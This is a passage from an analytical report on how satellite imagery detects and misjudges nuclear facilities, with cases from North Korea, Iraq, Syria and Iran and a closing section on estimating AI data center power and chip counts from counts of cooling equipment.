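If idle reactors produced a strong signal 31 percent of the time, the upper limit from all eight idle images, such a signal would be almost no evidence that a reactor was running. At 63 percent, the limit from three images, it would be evidence against the reactor running, which makes no physical sense and shows how little three images can establish. The true rate for reactors is probably well below either limit, because only the sun warms an unheated building and none of the eight idle images showed a strong signal. But the data do not show whether the rate is nearer 5 percent or 20 percent.

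The starting probability matters just as much. The 5 MWe reactor at Yongbyon runs most of the time, so an analyst might start with a 90 percent probability that it is running. With a false positive rate of 5 percent, a strong signal raises that to 98 percent and its absence lowers it to 86 percent, so a single image changes little. At an unfamiliar building with a 10 percent chance of holding a running reactor, a strong signal raises the probability only to 43 percent. Beyond Parallel's advice to trust a strong signal on its own is much safer at Yongbyon than at an unfamiliar building.

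Five images in a row without a strong signal would lower the probability from 50 percent to about 15 percent, unless the same thick roof or low power level hid the heat every time.

### Tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Optical images are sharper, but analysts can still misjudge what they show. In 1989, American satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines at Kumchang-ri, in northwestern North Korea, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Analysts grew more suspicious when they found that the military unit that had built Yongbyon was working there. Workers had removed enough soil to make room for a reactor or a reprocessing plant, and the dams and pipeline looked as if they could supply cooling water.

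The suspicion became public in August 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *15,000 North Koreans Working on Nuclear Project, Analysts Say* reported that American intelligence analysts believed a reactor or reprocessing plant was under construction and would take two to six years to finish. National security officials had reached no conclusion. FAS's *Kumchangni* records that in October a South Korean opposition lawmaker said the site would include both a reactor and a reprocessing plant and help North Korea produce enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. He cited the dam, the electric wiring and the presence of elite engineers as proof.

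Quinones (1998), in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, objected that such work was ordinary. He had been the State Department's desk officer for North Korea and had traveled widely there. He wrote that the country had put many factories and most military installations underground because of American bombing in the Korean War. At Yongbyon he had heard blasting inside a nearby mountain, which he concluded was for air-defense shelters. Some of his evidence was weaker than he thought. He had seen nothing unusual when he flew over the area northeast of Yongbyon, where press reports had placed the suspect site, but Kumchang-ri is to the northwest. His main advice, that Americans should visit the site before anyone drew conclusions, was still sound.

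North Korea agreed to a visit in March 1999. According to the State Department's official account, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), a team of 14 spent 20 to 22 May at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas of the main complex, crossing them several times on a route they chose themselves. Almost all the tunnels were still bare rock, and the team found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The American government concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, finished or under construction.

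North Korea had nine months' warning, so an empty tunnel alone would not be conclusive. The shape of the tunnels is better evidence, because workers could not easily have changed it to deceive the visitors. The team found the space unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, especially one like Yongbyon's, and poorly designed for reprocessing. The U.S. government added that North Korea could adapt such a large space with substantial modifications. A second team returned in May 2000 and found the complex unchanged and still empty, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

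The analysts were right about the tunnels, the dams and the scale of the work, but wrong about its purpose, which is still unknown. NTI repeats a defector's claim that the tunnels vent fumes from an underground uranium mill, but this is hard to believe because the mill is supposed to be about 30 km away.

### Trucks and extra photographs in Iraq

A more serious error came in October 2002, when American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tons of them. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons, found that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. The group found no credible sign of production since. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the failure, traces the claim about production mainly to satellite images.

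From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material to and from Iraqi ammunition depots. They suspected chemical weapons at about 11 sites. The most important sign was a distinctive tanker, the "Samarra-type" truck, which had regularly accompanied chemical shipments in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts also saw unusual security, which they linked to the Special Republican Guard, and freshly graded topsoil, which they took for an attempt to hide something.

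The analysts then made three inferences, each based on the one before. They took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons, inferred from the number of shipments that the army already had these weapons, and concluded that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Each step added uncertainty that the final estimate did not reflect. If each inference had an 80 percent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would have been only 51 percent. The first inference was wrong, which left the other two without support.

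The analysts had no false positive rate for the trucks. They knew that tankers of this type had accompanied chemical weapons in the past, but not how often the same tankers visited depots that had none. The commission suggests that the tankers may have been there to supply water or fight fires. After the war, the agency that interprets American satellite images re-examined the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites with the strongest indications. Drawing on inspections and interviews with former commanders, it concluded that the activity was ordinary maintenance and logistics. It also judged that the grading at such sites could be routine, and it could not confirm the link to the Special Republican Guard.

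The apparent increase in activity may also have come from more frequent photography. American satellites had mostly been photographing Iraq to support the no-fly zones, but in 2001 and 2002 the number of images aimed at suspected weapons programs more than doubled. The United States expanded its coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more trucks. Many of the analysts did not know about the change. Suppose a tanker is at a depot one day in ten. Ten pictures a month, each on a different day, would show it about once, and 25 would show it two or three times, even though activity at the depot had not changed. The share of pictures with a tanker would stay at 10 percent, so analysts should compare that share over time.

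Even that comparison requires earlier pictures, and analysts had no baseline for Al Musayyib because it had not been photographed regularly before March 2002. The commission says the extra photographs likely contributed to the mistake, though it does not claim they explain the whole increase. It also says analysts could just as easily have attributed what they saw to the change in coverage.

Analysts today can make the same error, because they still look hardest at places they suspect. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) notes that commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day at high resolution, while one person can review about 100. Analysts therefore see more trucks at suspected sites because they look there more.

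The agencies' assumptions made them readier to accept the images. They had missed most of Iraq's nuclear program before the Gulf War. In November 1990 they had judged that Iraq would probably not have a bomb until the late 1990s, partly because they had not detected a coordinated program. After being fooled once, some analysts came to treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Reports of mobile germ-weapon laboratories, almost all fabricated by one source, added to their confidence that Iraq had chemical weapons. In the terms of the reactor example, they gave chemical weapons such a high starting probability that they took even an ambiguous truck as confirmation.

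### Images as a reason to inspect

Many image analysts would accept most of these criticisms and reply that satellite images are meant to show inspectors where to go. The American imagery agency had cautioned that images alone cannot prove or disprove a link to chemical weapons. Zhang and Bernstein make the same argument for nuclear plants. On this view, Kumchang-ri was a success because the images identified a place worth visiting and the visit settled the immediate question.

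False positives then do much less harm. If a strong signal at an unfamiliar site means a 43 percent chance of a running reactor, inspectors would find one in slightly more than two visits on average. At 16 percent, they would need about six visits. That many may be acceptable when inspections are routine, but access to Kumchang-ri took months of negotiation. North Korea first asked for $300 million and later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about the same amount. According to the Arms Control Association, the American government insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian.

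False negatives are harder to excuse than false positives, because nobody asks to inspect a building that looks harmless. Analysts overlooked the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon until North Korea showed it to Siegfried Hecker, and a plain outer building helped to hide Syria's reactor. No one can calculate an overall success rate from the famous cases, because the outcome usually becomes known only when inspectors, soldiers or the state itself reveal what is inside, and a site that nobody suspected may never be counted.

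Sometimes inspectors cannot visit a site. The IAEA's August 2026 findings on North Korea again relied on satellite images and open sources, Reuters reported. In June 2025 the agency noted that the second enrichment building at Yongbyon resembled Kangson. That reading was right, but the agency needed photographs that North Korea chose to publish to confirm it, as ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) describes.

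## Hiding a plant under roofs, insulation or rock

A state that wants to keep inspectors away from a secret weapons plant has good reason to disguise it. Soviet planners were already thinking about disguise in November 1945, when they were choosing a site for their first plutonium reactors and had to worry only about aircraft.

### A lake instead of cooling towers

The first site proposed for the Soviet plant that became the Mayak complex was near the Ufa River. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, argued against it in a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the project. In the letter, which Bukharin quotes, Kurchatov warned that the water in the cooling towers would be at about 80°C and that the steam, especially in winter, would reveal the plant. Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals could cool the reactors without towers. The main objection to the lake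 was that enemy pilots could use it as a landmark, but Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape. The government moved the plant to the lake.

Lake cooling removes the plume but heats the water. A 1940s camera could not record a lake's temperature, although it could show a patch that stayed open when the rest froze. Thermal satellites can now detect a large area of warm water directly, as Landsat did at Chernobyl's cooling pond. In *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled* (2016), a European Commission study of reactor cooling, Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues therefore consider Kurchatov's approach less effective today.

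The Soviet government also protected Mayak's secrecy by banning all flights over the complex. Bukharin says the first plane to cross it in almost 15 years was the U-2 that the Soviets shot down on 1 May 1960. By 1965 American analysts had nevertheless identified every Soviet center that made bomb material, including Zheleznogorsk, which had nuclear facilities inside a mountain.

The Soviet Union was much better at hiding what happened inside its buildings. From overhead pictures and studies of the power grid, American analysts estimated reasonably accurately how much electricity the gaseous diffusion plants used, but they did not know how efficiently the plants used it. They also missed the switch to centrifuges. In a July 1964 intelligence estimate, they judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, but an industrial centrifuge plant at Novouralsk was fully operational that year.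 When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet program, patented the centrifuge design in the West, Soviet officials kept quiet because a protest would have revealed their interest in it.

### Al Kibar's false walls

Syria hid a reactor by disguising its building. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the case. American intelligence officials had suspected for years that Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work, and in 2005 they received indications of a project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Analysts searched satellite pictures and found a large, unidentified building there, near the Euphrates, at a place they called al Kibar.

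Nothing about the exterior of Syria's reactor building suggested its purpose. Analysts could see no large electrical supply, ventilation or cooling system. After finishing the main hall, Syria had added thin outer walls and a light roof, which disguised an outline much like that of the 5 MWe reactor at Yongbyon. The building also stood in a canyon, behind an earth mound. Analysts looked through older images, but the only sharp one showed the building after its exterior was complete. Construction had probably started in 2001, and a sharp image taken before the false walls went up might have identified the reactor. An analyst using an interpretation key that started with visible cooling systems would have wrongly ruled out a reactor at the first step.

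The cooling system was hard to recognize. A pipeline ran up the canyon from the river to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through heat exchangers in the building, and a second pipeline would have returned it to the river. The warm water might have been hard to find even with the reactor running. The officials thought the reactor was similar in size to Yongbyon's, which produces about 25 MWt. If the Euphrates carried 300 cubic meters per second, that much heat would warm the whole river by only 0.02°C, so an analyst would have needed a sharp thermal image of the outfall. The reactor never ran, so it produced no heat for a sensor to detect.

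Photographs from the ground exposed the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar. In spring 2007 American intelligence obtained dozens of handheld pictures of the building's interior and exterior, some taken before the false walls went up. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel and the tubes for its fuel and control rods. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images, confirming that both showed the same building. Satellites had helped them find the site, but only after they had learned from other intelligence which region to search. CIA Director Michael Hayden likewise began his account with the cooperation between Syria and North Korea, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008).

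Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria covered the exposed reactor vessel with tarpaulins and did much of the clearing at night. On 10 October it blew up what was left. The demolition destroyed the light outer structure first and left the heavy concrete where satellites could photograph it. The officials said the layout of the concrete matched a gas-cooled reactor. By late October Syria had buried the debris. It later put up a new metal building on the spot and began connecting the site's pumps to a water treatment plant, which would have given them an innocent purpose.

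President Bashar al-Assad said that Israel had hit "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The hasty cleanup does not disprove this, because a state might also want to hide the remains of a secret missile plant. The exposed concrete is better evidence. American officials had a reason to promote their story, because they hoped publicity would put pressure on Syria, North Korea and Iran, but the concrete matched handheld photographs they had obtained months before the bombing.

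### The Yongbyon reactor's new roof

North Korea may have made its 5 MWe reactor building harder to monitor, though it does not hide the reactor's existence. 38 North's *Yongbyon's 5 MWe Reactor Undergoes a Makeover* (2025) compares an image from February 2025, when rust and soil covered the roof and walls, with one from July, when both were clean. The surrounding support buildings also got new roofing. Warm water flowed into the Kuryong River throughout the work.

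Bruce Songhak Chung, a South Korean remote-sensing specialist, then found that the reactor building no longer looked warm in Landsat images. He reported the temperatures in two articles for Daily NK.

| Date | Reactor building | Surroundings | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2025 | 22 to 23°C | 19°C on average | Not given |
| 3 November 2025 | 3 to 4°C | Warmer on average | 8°C near the shore |
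| 21 December 2025 | −5 to −6°C | −2 to −7°C | 0 to −1°C |
| 22 January 2026 | −14 to −15°C | −11°C on average | Not given |

The reactor was probably running on all four dates, which fell within its seventh cycle. On 3 November there was foam where water from its pump station entered the river, and in late January snow and ice had melted along the bank.

Chung believes that North Korea covered the walls and roof with insulation, perhaps urethane foam. In his first Daily NK article, he leans toward concealment as the purpose. In his second, he leaves open whether North Korea wanted to save heat or obstruct satellite observation.

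Flowing fresh water can't get much colder than 0°C, so in a hard frost a river is usually warmer than the roofs beside it. The comparison with the river is therefore less striking than it sounds. On 21 December the reactor building was within the temperature range of its surroundings. The puzzle is why the building was no warmer than its surroundings, and why it was colder than average on two of the other dates.

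Insulation could reasonably explain the missing warmth. On a −5°C day, a building at 20°C would warm a roof like Portsmouth's by about 6°C without insulation, but by less than 1°C with 10 cm of mineral wool. However, insulation cannot make a heated roof colder than an unheated one, so it does not explain why the building was colder than average.

Landsat's coarse pixels make the change even harder to attribute to insulation alone. If the roof fills 15 percent of a 100 m pixel, insulating it would lower the reading by less than 1°C. But in Chung's figures, the building goes from 3 or 4°C above the local average in April to 3 or 4°C below it in January. Neighboring buildings, which also have new roofing, may have contributed.

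A new surface could make the roof look colder than it is. If bare metal with an emissivity of 0.2 replaced a material with an emissivity of 0.95 over 15 percent of a pixel, the reading would fall by about 5°C. But Chung describes the new exterior as brightly colored, which suggests paint, and most paints have an emissivity of about 0.9 whatever their color, so a painted roof would look only slightly colder than it is. The roof may actually be colder by day, because clean, pale paint absorbs less sunlight than rust and dirt. With the sunlight that Bernstein assumed at Portsmouth, reducing the absorbed share from 80 to 40 percent would cool a roof by 6 or 7°C in still air.

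Chung's comparison also mixes seasons. His one image from before the work is from late April, when the sun is high, and the three later ones are from November to January. Before the new roof, Beyond Parallel found a strong Landsat signal in only about a third of the months with a reactor running. At that rate, three images in a row would lack a strong signal about 30 percent of the time even without any work on the building. Colder-than-average readings are more unusual than weak ones, so the work probably had some effect. Chung needs winter images from before 2025 to show how much.

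Deliberate concealment is the least convincing of the possible main reasons for the work. The warm water still enters the river in plain view, and even before the work, analysts relied on it more than on the roof. North Korea had also been renovating the rest of Yongbyon since 2022, and the reactor building was badly neglected. Officials may have welcomed any loss of thermal evidence, but the images cannot show their intentions and do not directly show insulation.

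If snow now stays on the reactor roof in weather that used to melt it, insulation is the likely reason. Snow also has an emissivity close to 1, so a thermal image of a snow-covered roof gives nearly its true temperature, whatever paint is underneath. Sharp night images would help too, because the sun isn't heating the roof when they are taken. HotSat-1 showed the building as warm in December 2023, and HotSat-2 could take a comparable image.

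Chung also reported a light on the road from the reactor to the reprocessing laboratory at 1:30 a.m. on 28 January 2026. The rest of the complex was dark, and he took the light for vehicle headlights. Night hides trucks from optical satellites, so a sensor that detects faint light could be useful. But the pixels of the sensor he used are about 750 m wide, too large to distinguish a truck from a construction lamp.

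### Cooling a reactor with groundwater

At Al Kibar, Syria hid the cooling-water route to the river. Kim and colleagues consider a reactor that would need no river or lake because it would draw groundwater from one well and return the heated water underground through another. They conclude that this method could work for a small plutonium reactor in places with suitable rock and enough groundwater, though nobody has confirmed that such a reactor exists.

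Such a reactor would have no steam plume or warm outfall. An analyst might see only wellheads, with some source of electricity for the pumps. Landsat-type sensors would probably miss the underground heat, because little of it would reach the surface and the sun warms slopes and soils unevenly anyway. If the warm water ever emerged at a spring, it could do so long after the reactor had started, and after the rock had cooled it. A thermal image might therefore reveal nothing while the reactor was running.

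Other measurements might detect some effects. Pumping can make the ground sink or rise slightly, and radar satellites can measure changes of about a millimeter in dry areas. Pumping can also alter soil moisture or cause small earthquakes. Sensors in springs and wells could record temperature changes that do not follow the weather. Drilling and regular well maintenance would sometimes be visible, and a failure could send water or steam to the surface.

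All of these signs have ordinary causes, and water wells are so common that treating each one as suspicious would leave analysts with far too many sites to check. Kim and colleagues suggest giving priority to places where both the geology and the buildings would suit a reactor, and they accept that only an on-site inspection may settle the matter. Their study does not show that anyone has built such a reactor. For now, it is most useful as a warning against ruling out a small reactor just because no cooling system is visible.

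### What tunneling shows

Underground reactors still have to discard their heat. A 25 MWt reactor inside a mountain would need about as much cooling water or air as one in a desert, so some of its cooling system would normally remain outdoors. A centrifuge plant is much easier to bury because it gives off much less heat, about 0.2 MW at most for a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Less than 20 cubic meters of air per second could carry that heat away if the air warmed by 10°C.

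Iran has put its most important enrichment plants underground. At Natanz it secretly built an underground hall, which became public in late 2002 and eventually held more than 18,400 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The Fordow plant was about 80 to 100 m below the surface. At that depth the machines' heat does not noticeably warm the ground above, so the roof equation is not useful. The digging and the openings are still visible.

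| Sign | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Heaps of excavated rock | How much rock workers have removed, and when | Depth, or whether the space is a hall or a long tunnel |
| Tunnel entrances | Where people and vehicles go in | What goes in between images |
| Roads | Heavy construction or regular deliveries | What the trucks carry |
| Power lines and generators | Equipment inside | The type of equipment |
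| Ventilation openings | Space for people or machines | What warms the air |

Excavated rock, called spoil, gives the best measure of an underground site's size, but many layouts can produce the same heap. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap of 90,000 cubic meters means workers dug out about 60,000 cubic meters of solid rock. That could be a 1.2 km tunnel with a cross-section of 50 square meters, or a hall 10 m high with a floor of 6,000 square meters. The tunnel might hold only missiles, but the hall, if filled with centrifuges as densely as North Korea's halls, could make 150 to 270 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

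Power lines and ventilation are similarly ambiguous. A modest power line does not rule out a centrifuge plant, and a cable may run underground. In winter, warm air at a ventilation opening is even weaker evidence, because rock stays close to the yearly average temperature and air from an empty tunnel would also be warmer than the air outside.

Ventilation shafts can help locate underground rooms. Before the American attack of 22 June 2025, Iran put concrete pads over Fordow's ventilation shafts. The bombs left six craters above a shaft that led to the centrifuge hall, according to CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026). CSIS thinks the precision of the attack reflected detailed intelligence, possibly including blueprints, so the planners probably did not work out the layout from satellite images alone.

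### Pickaxe Mountain

After a fire, probably sabotage, destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, the head of Iran's nuclear program announced that a replacement would go "in the heart of the mountain near Natanz". Workers have since dug a large tunnel complex under Pickaxe Mountain, about 2 km south of the enrichment plant. Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information about the site and access to it.

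The space inside may be large enough for enrichment as well as assembly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Security Perimeter Around Mt. Kolang Gaz La Tunnel Complex* suggests that Iran could secretly install a few thousand advanced centrifuges there. In the institute's *Iran's Natanz Tunnel Complex*, a Western intelligence official says there is strong reason to believe that Iran is building an enrichment plant at the site. The institute could not confirm this, and the available floor space shows only that such a plant would fit.

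Analysts also disagreed about the pace of construction. In *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, Rodgers compared images from 30 June and 30 September 2025 and concluded that Iran had stepped up work after the June strikes and built a wall around the whole site. In *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) saw the same work as the late stages of an existing project that had not sped up. Their account is more convincing because it uses earlier images. The wall was already complete by late March except for parts of the west side, so most of it could not have been a response to the June strikes.

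A later CSIS study, from 2026, uses a much longer series, comparing six years of radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites with optical images from Sentinel-2. It checks the results against sharper commercial images from July and August 2026. The study divides the work into heavy construction until April 2024, a quieter phase until January 2026, and then a new surge. The summer of 2025, which Rodgers found busy, falls in the quieter phase, although CSIS notes some changes late that year.

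During the surge, radar changes appeared along every road at once. Commercial images showed new concrete on the roads and around the tunnel entrances, and workers had flattened or removed spoil heaps. CSIS concludes that Iran had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior, which is sensible because continued digging should add spoil. The claim that road activity was higher than ever is weaker, because Iran was paving these roads at the time, and a new surface can change the radar signal just as passing trucks can.

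In a memorandum of 17 June 2026, Iran promised to keep its nuclear program as it was. CSIS found from the images that construction at Pickaxe continued at a high rate. Whether this broke the promise depends on what "status quo" meant for a site already under construction.

CSIS could not confirm or refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain in autumn 2025. It doubted that the site could enrich uranium yet, because construction was continuing, security had not increased and only construction vehicles were visible. The unfinished construction is the best of these reasons. Crates of centrifuges could arrive in a few ordinary trucks, and a state can store machines in a tunnel long before it is ready to run them. Cook (2026) reports in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that on 26 November President Trump said the United States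 had seen no recent "real activity" in the area, but indoor work could continue without much visible activity.

Analysts also cannot be sure from the images how deep the halls are. Some estimates put them 80 to 100 m down, while the Institute for Science and International Security thinks they are deeper than Fordow's. CSIS objects that such estimates rely on the amount of spoil, which is much the same whether a tunnel slopes up, slopes down or stays level. Elevation maps are more helpful because they show how much rock lies above any assumed route, but the analyst still has to guess the route.

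### The tunnels near Behjatabad

Analysts know even less about a new site near Behjatabad, about 62 km from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear complex. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first land clearing to December 2025, with excavation visible by April 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026). A possible perimeter fence, under construction in November, could enclose about 49 square kilometers if completed.

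In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) followed the digging in Planet's daily 3 m images. New roads led to construction buildings and a small area with earth banks, probably for storing explosives. Workers first dug into the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. The spoil there was red or burgundy, while the entrances still in use produced gray and gold rock, so Lair infers that the western rock may have been unsuitable for tunneling. He expects five entrances and estimates from elevation maps that the tunnels could be 150 to 200 m deep or more, depending on which way they turn.

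Lair thinks the site is probably a missile base for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, because its location and entrances resemble those of other bases. The institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out". The two statements are compatible, but Lair's is more useful because later images can test it. Missile bases usually have garages and buildings for checking missiles, and he would reconsider if Iran finished the site without them. The site's position midway between two nuclear complexes is weak evidence of a nuclear purpose, since Iran has many underground military sites. The tunnels at Kumchang-ri also looked suspicious but turned out to be empty.

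### Roofs over bombed buildings

Iran built roofs over two bombed buildings, one at Natanz and one at Isfahan. CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026) describes Planet images of both roofs. At Natanz, workers began covering the destroyed pilot enrichment plant in December 2025 and finished by the end of the month. Iran International (2025) reported that on 13 December, panels lay across the remains of an anti-drone cage but a large hole was still open. Iran finished the Isfahan roof in early January.

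Several experts told CBS News that the roofs were probably meant to hide a search for surviving equipment or uranium. This is plausible at Natanz, where the pilot plant had been making uranium enriched to 60 percent. It is less plausible at Isfahan. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) reports that workers there had removed most of the rubble in the open before they repaired the steel frame and added a roof. As of 22 January, at least the visible south side had no wall panels. Iran may have wanted to reuse the building, with the roof keeping out rain and blocking the view from satellites.

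A roof hides the work below it from optical satellites, and a metal roof also blocks ordinary imaging radar. Vehicles, removed debris and new power connections may still be visible outside. Analysts can also look for gaps in the cover, as they did at Taleghan 2, a former nuclear weapons development site at Parchin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* includes an earlier picture in which a temporary cover hides the work completely.

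The new construction was later briefly exposed. Images in L'Orient Today's *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions* (2026) show a bare frame on 12 October 2025 and a large metal cylinder on 14 November. By 24 January 2026 concrete covered the site. One analyst thought Iran had then spread soil on top to disguise the concrete's color, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Satellite Images Show Iran Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (2026). The cylinder led the institute to suspect a chamber for testing high explosives. Images from before October or after January would have given no reason to suspect one.

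Iran used soil differently at Isfahan's tunnels, where it may be storing much of its highly enriched uranium. On 29 January 2026 Albright and colleagues saw six dump trucks carrying soil toward the entrances. By 9 February Iran had buried all three entrances, according to Ynetnews' *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying strategic sites amid US tensions* (2026). The soil protects the tunnels from attack and hides the doors, but it also makes it easier to detect uranium being removed through these entrances. Iran would have to dig them out first, and satellites have a good chance of seeing fresh earth and excavators. Satellites cannot show how much uranium was inside when the entrances closed, or whether there is another way out.

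## Measuring known data centers from above

A large AI data center, a building full of computer chips that train and run AI models, gives off hundreds of times as much heat as a small centrifuge plant. The chips store none of the energy they use, so almost all the site's electricity leaves as heat. A site drawing 100 MW has to remove about 100 MW of heat while its chips are working, four times as much as Yongbyon's 5 MWe reactor gives off. If the cooling equipment cannot keep up, the chips overheat and operators have to slow them down or switch them off. An analyst who knows the site's cooling capacity can therefore put an upper limit on how much computing it can do.

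### Where the heat comes out

If the 100 MW enters a building with 10 hectares of roof, it amounts to 1,000 watts per square meter of roof, about the strength of sunlight at noon. A roof like Portsmouth's conducts about 5 watts per square meter for each degree of difference between the air inside and the roof's outer surface, so the air would have to be 200°C hotter than that surface for all the heat to leave through the roof. Operators keep the hall near room temperature. At 25°C inside and 4°C outside, about 8 MW would escape through that roof, or about 1 MW if it contained 10 cm of mineral wool. Machinery on the roof or beside the building removes the rest.

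SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data center forecasts, describes how heat leaves the building in a common design. Fans in the servers blow hot air into the hall, indoor units transfer the heat to cold water, and the water carries it to chillers and cooling towers. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, which blow outside air over coils of refrigerant. Cooling towers have fewer, larger fans and evaporate water, as they do at a reactor. An analyst can learn far more by counting this equipment than by measuring the roof's temperature.

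### From fans to chips

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, does this counting for an open database that it announced in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the institute often has little direct information about a site's power, but can estimate it from the cooling equipment and then use it to estimate computing capacity and cost.

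The procedure in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with finding the site. Most leads come from news reports, company announcements and existing databases. For example, Epoch's researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the county, found large buildings on freshly cleared land, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. In China the substation is often inside a building, so analysts may see only the cables coming out.

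Next, the researchers date the construction. Free 10 m images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when workers cleared the land and put on the roofs, because both change many pixels at once. To see the cooling equipment, Epoch buys images with pixels of 30 cm or less, which show individual fans.

The researchers then identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their size. Epoch has compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends strongly on the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which by the industry's usual conversion corresponds to about 212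 MW.

Two formulas turn cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computers and their network use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead, which accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, is between 1 and the peak PUE. The Omaha building's 210 MW of cooling could therefore support about 175 to 210 MW of IT power.

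The last step converts power to chips. Epoch divides the IT power by the power of one chip and by an overhead factor, typically about 1.74 in total, for the other parts of the servers and the network. It then expresses the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed. One H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

An analyst can infer little about a site's computing capacity from its power without also knowing which chips are inside. The table scales Epoch's figures for three sites to 100 MW of IT power.

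| Main chip | Site | H100-equivalents per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Colossus 1, Memphis, September 2024 | 72,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | Colossus 2, Memphis, October 2025 | 116,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Horinger, China, August 2026 | 48,000 |

Satellite images cannot show the chips inside a building, so when a company has not said what it installed, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was probably buying about three months before the building opened. A new building filled with old chips would look the same from above. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power use were all hard to determine from satellite images. Epoch's work suggests they were right about the chips but too pessimistic about power use.

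### How large the errors are

Epoch warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. This roughly twofold range is narrower than the threefold range in the plutonium example for a small reactor.

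Where Epoch had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This range may understate the model's error at other sites, because Epoch had tuned the model using the same reference data, and the errors were larger before the tuning. A fair test would use sites not used in the tuning.

Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, comes closer to an independent check. SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers there on 22 August 2025 and put their capacity at roughly 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 in an image from 8 September and also estimates 200 MW. SpaceX later stated in a stock market filing that its first cluster at the site had about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes this to cover only the servers and adds 14 percent for the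 rest of the IT equipment, which makes 239 MW. The estimate from the chillers was about 16 percent below that figure. Musk had already made the number of chips public, however, so the test was not blind.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch first mistook the machines at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The researchers realized this was implausible for a building of that size and later learned the machines were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area. A smaller mistake of this kind could easily go unnoticed. Epoch's model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

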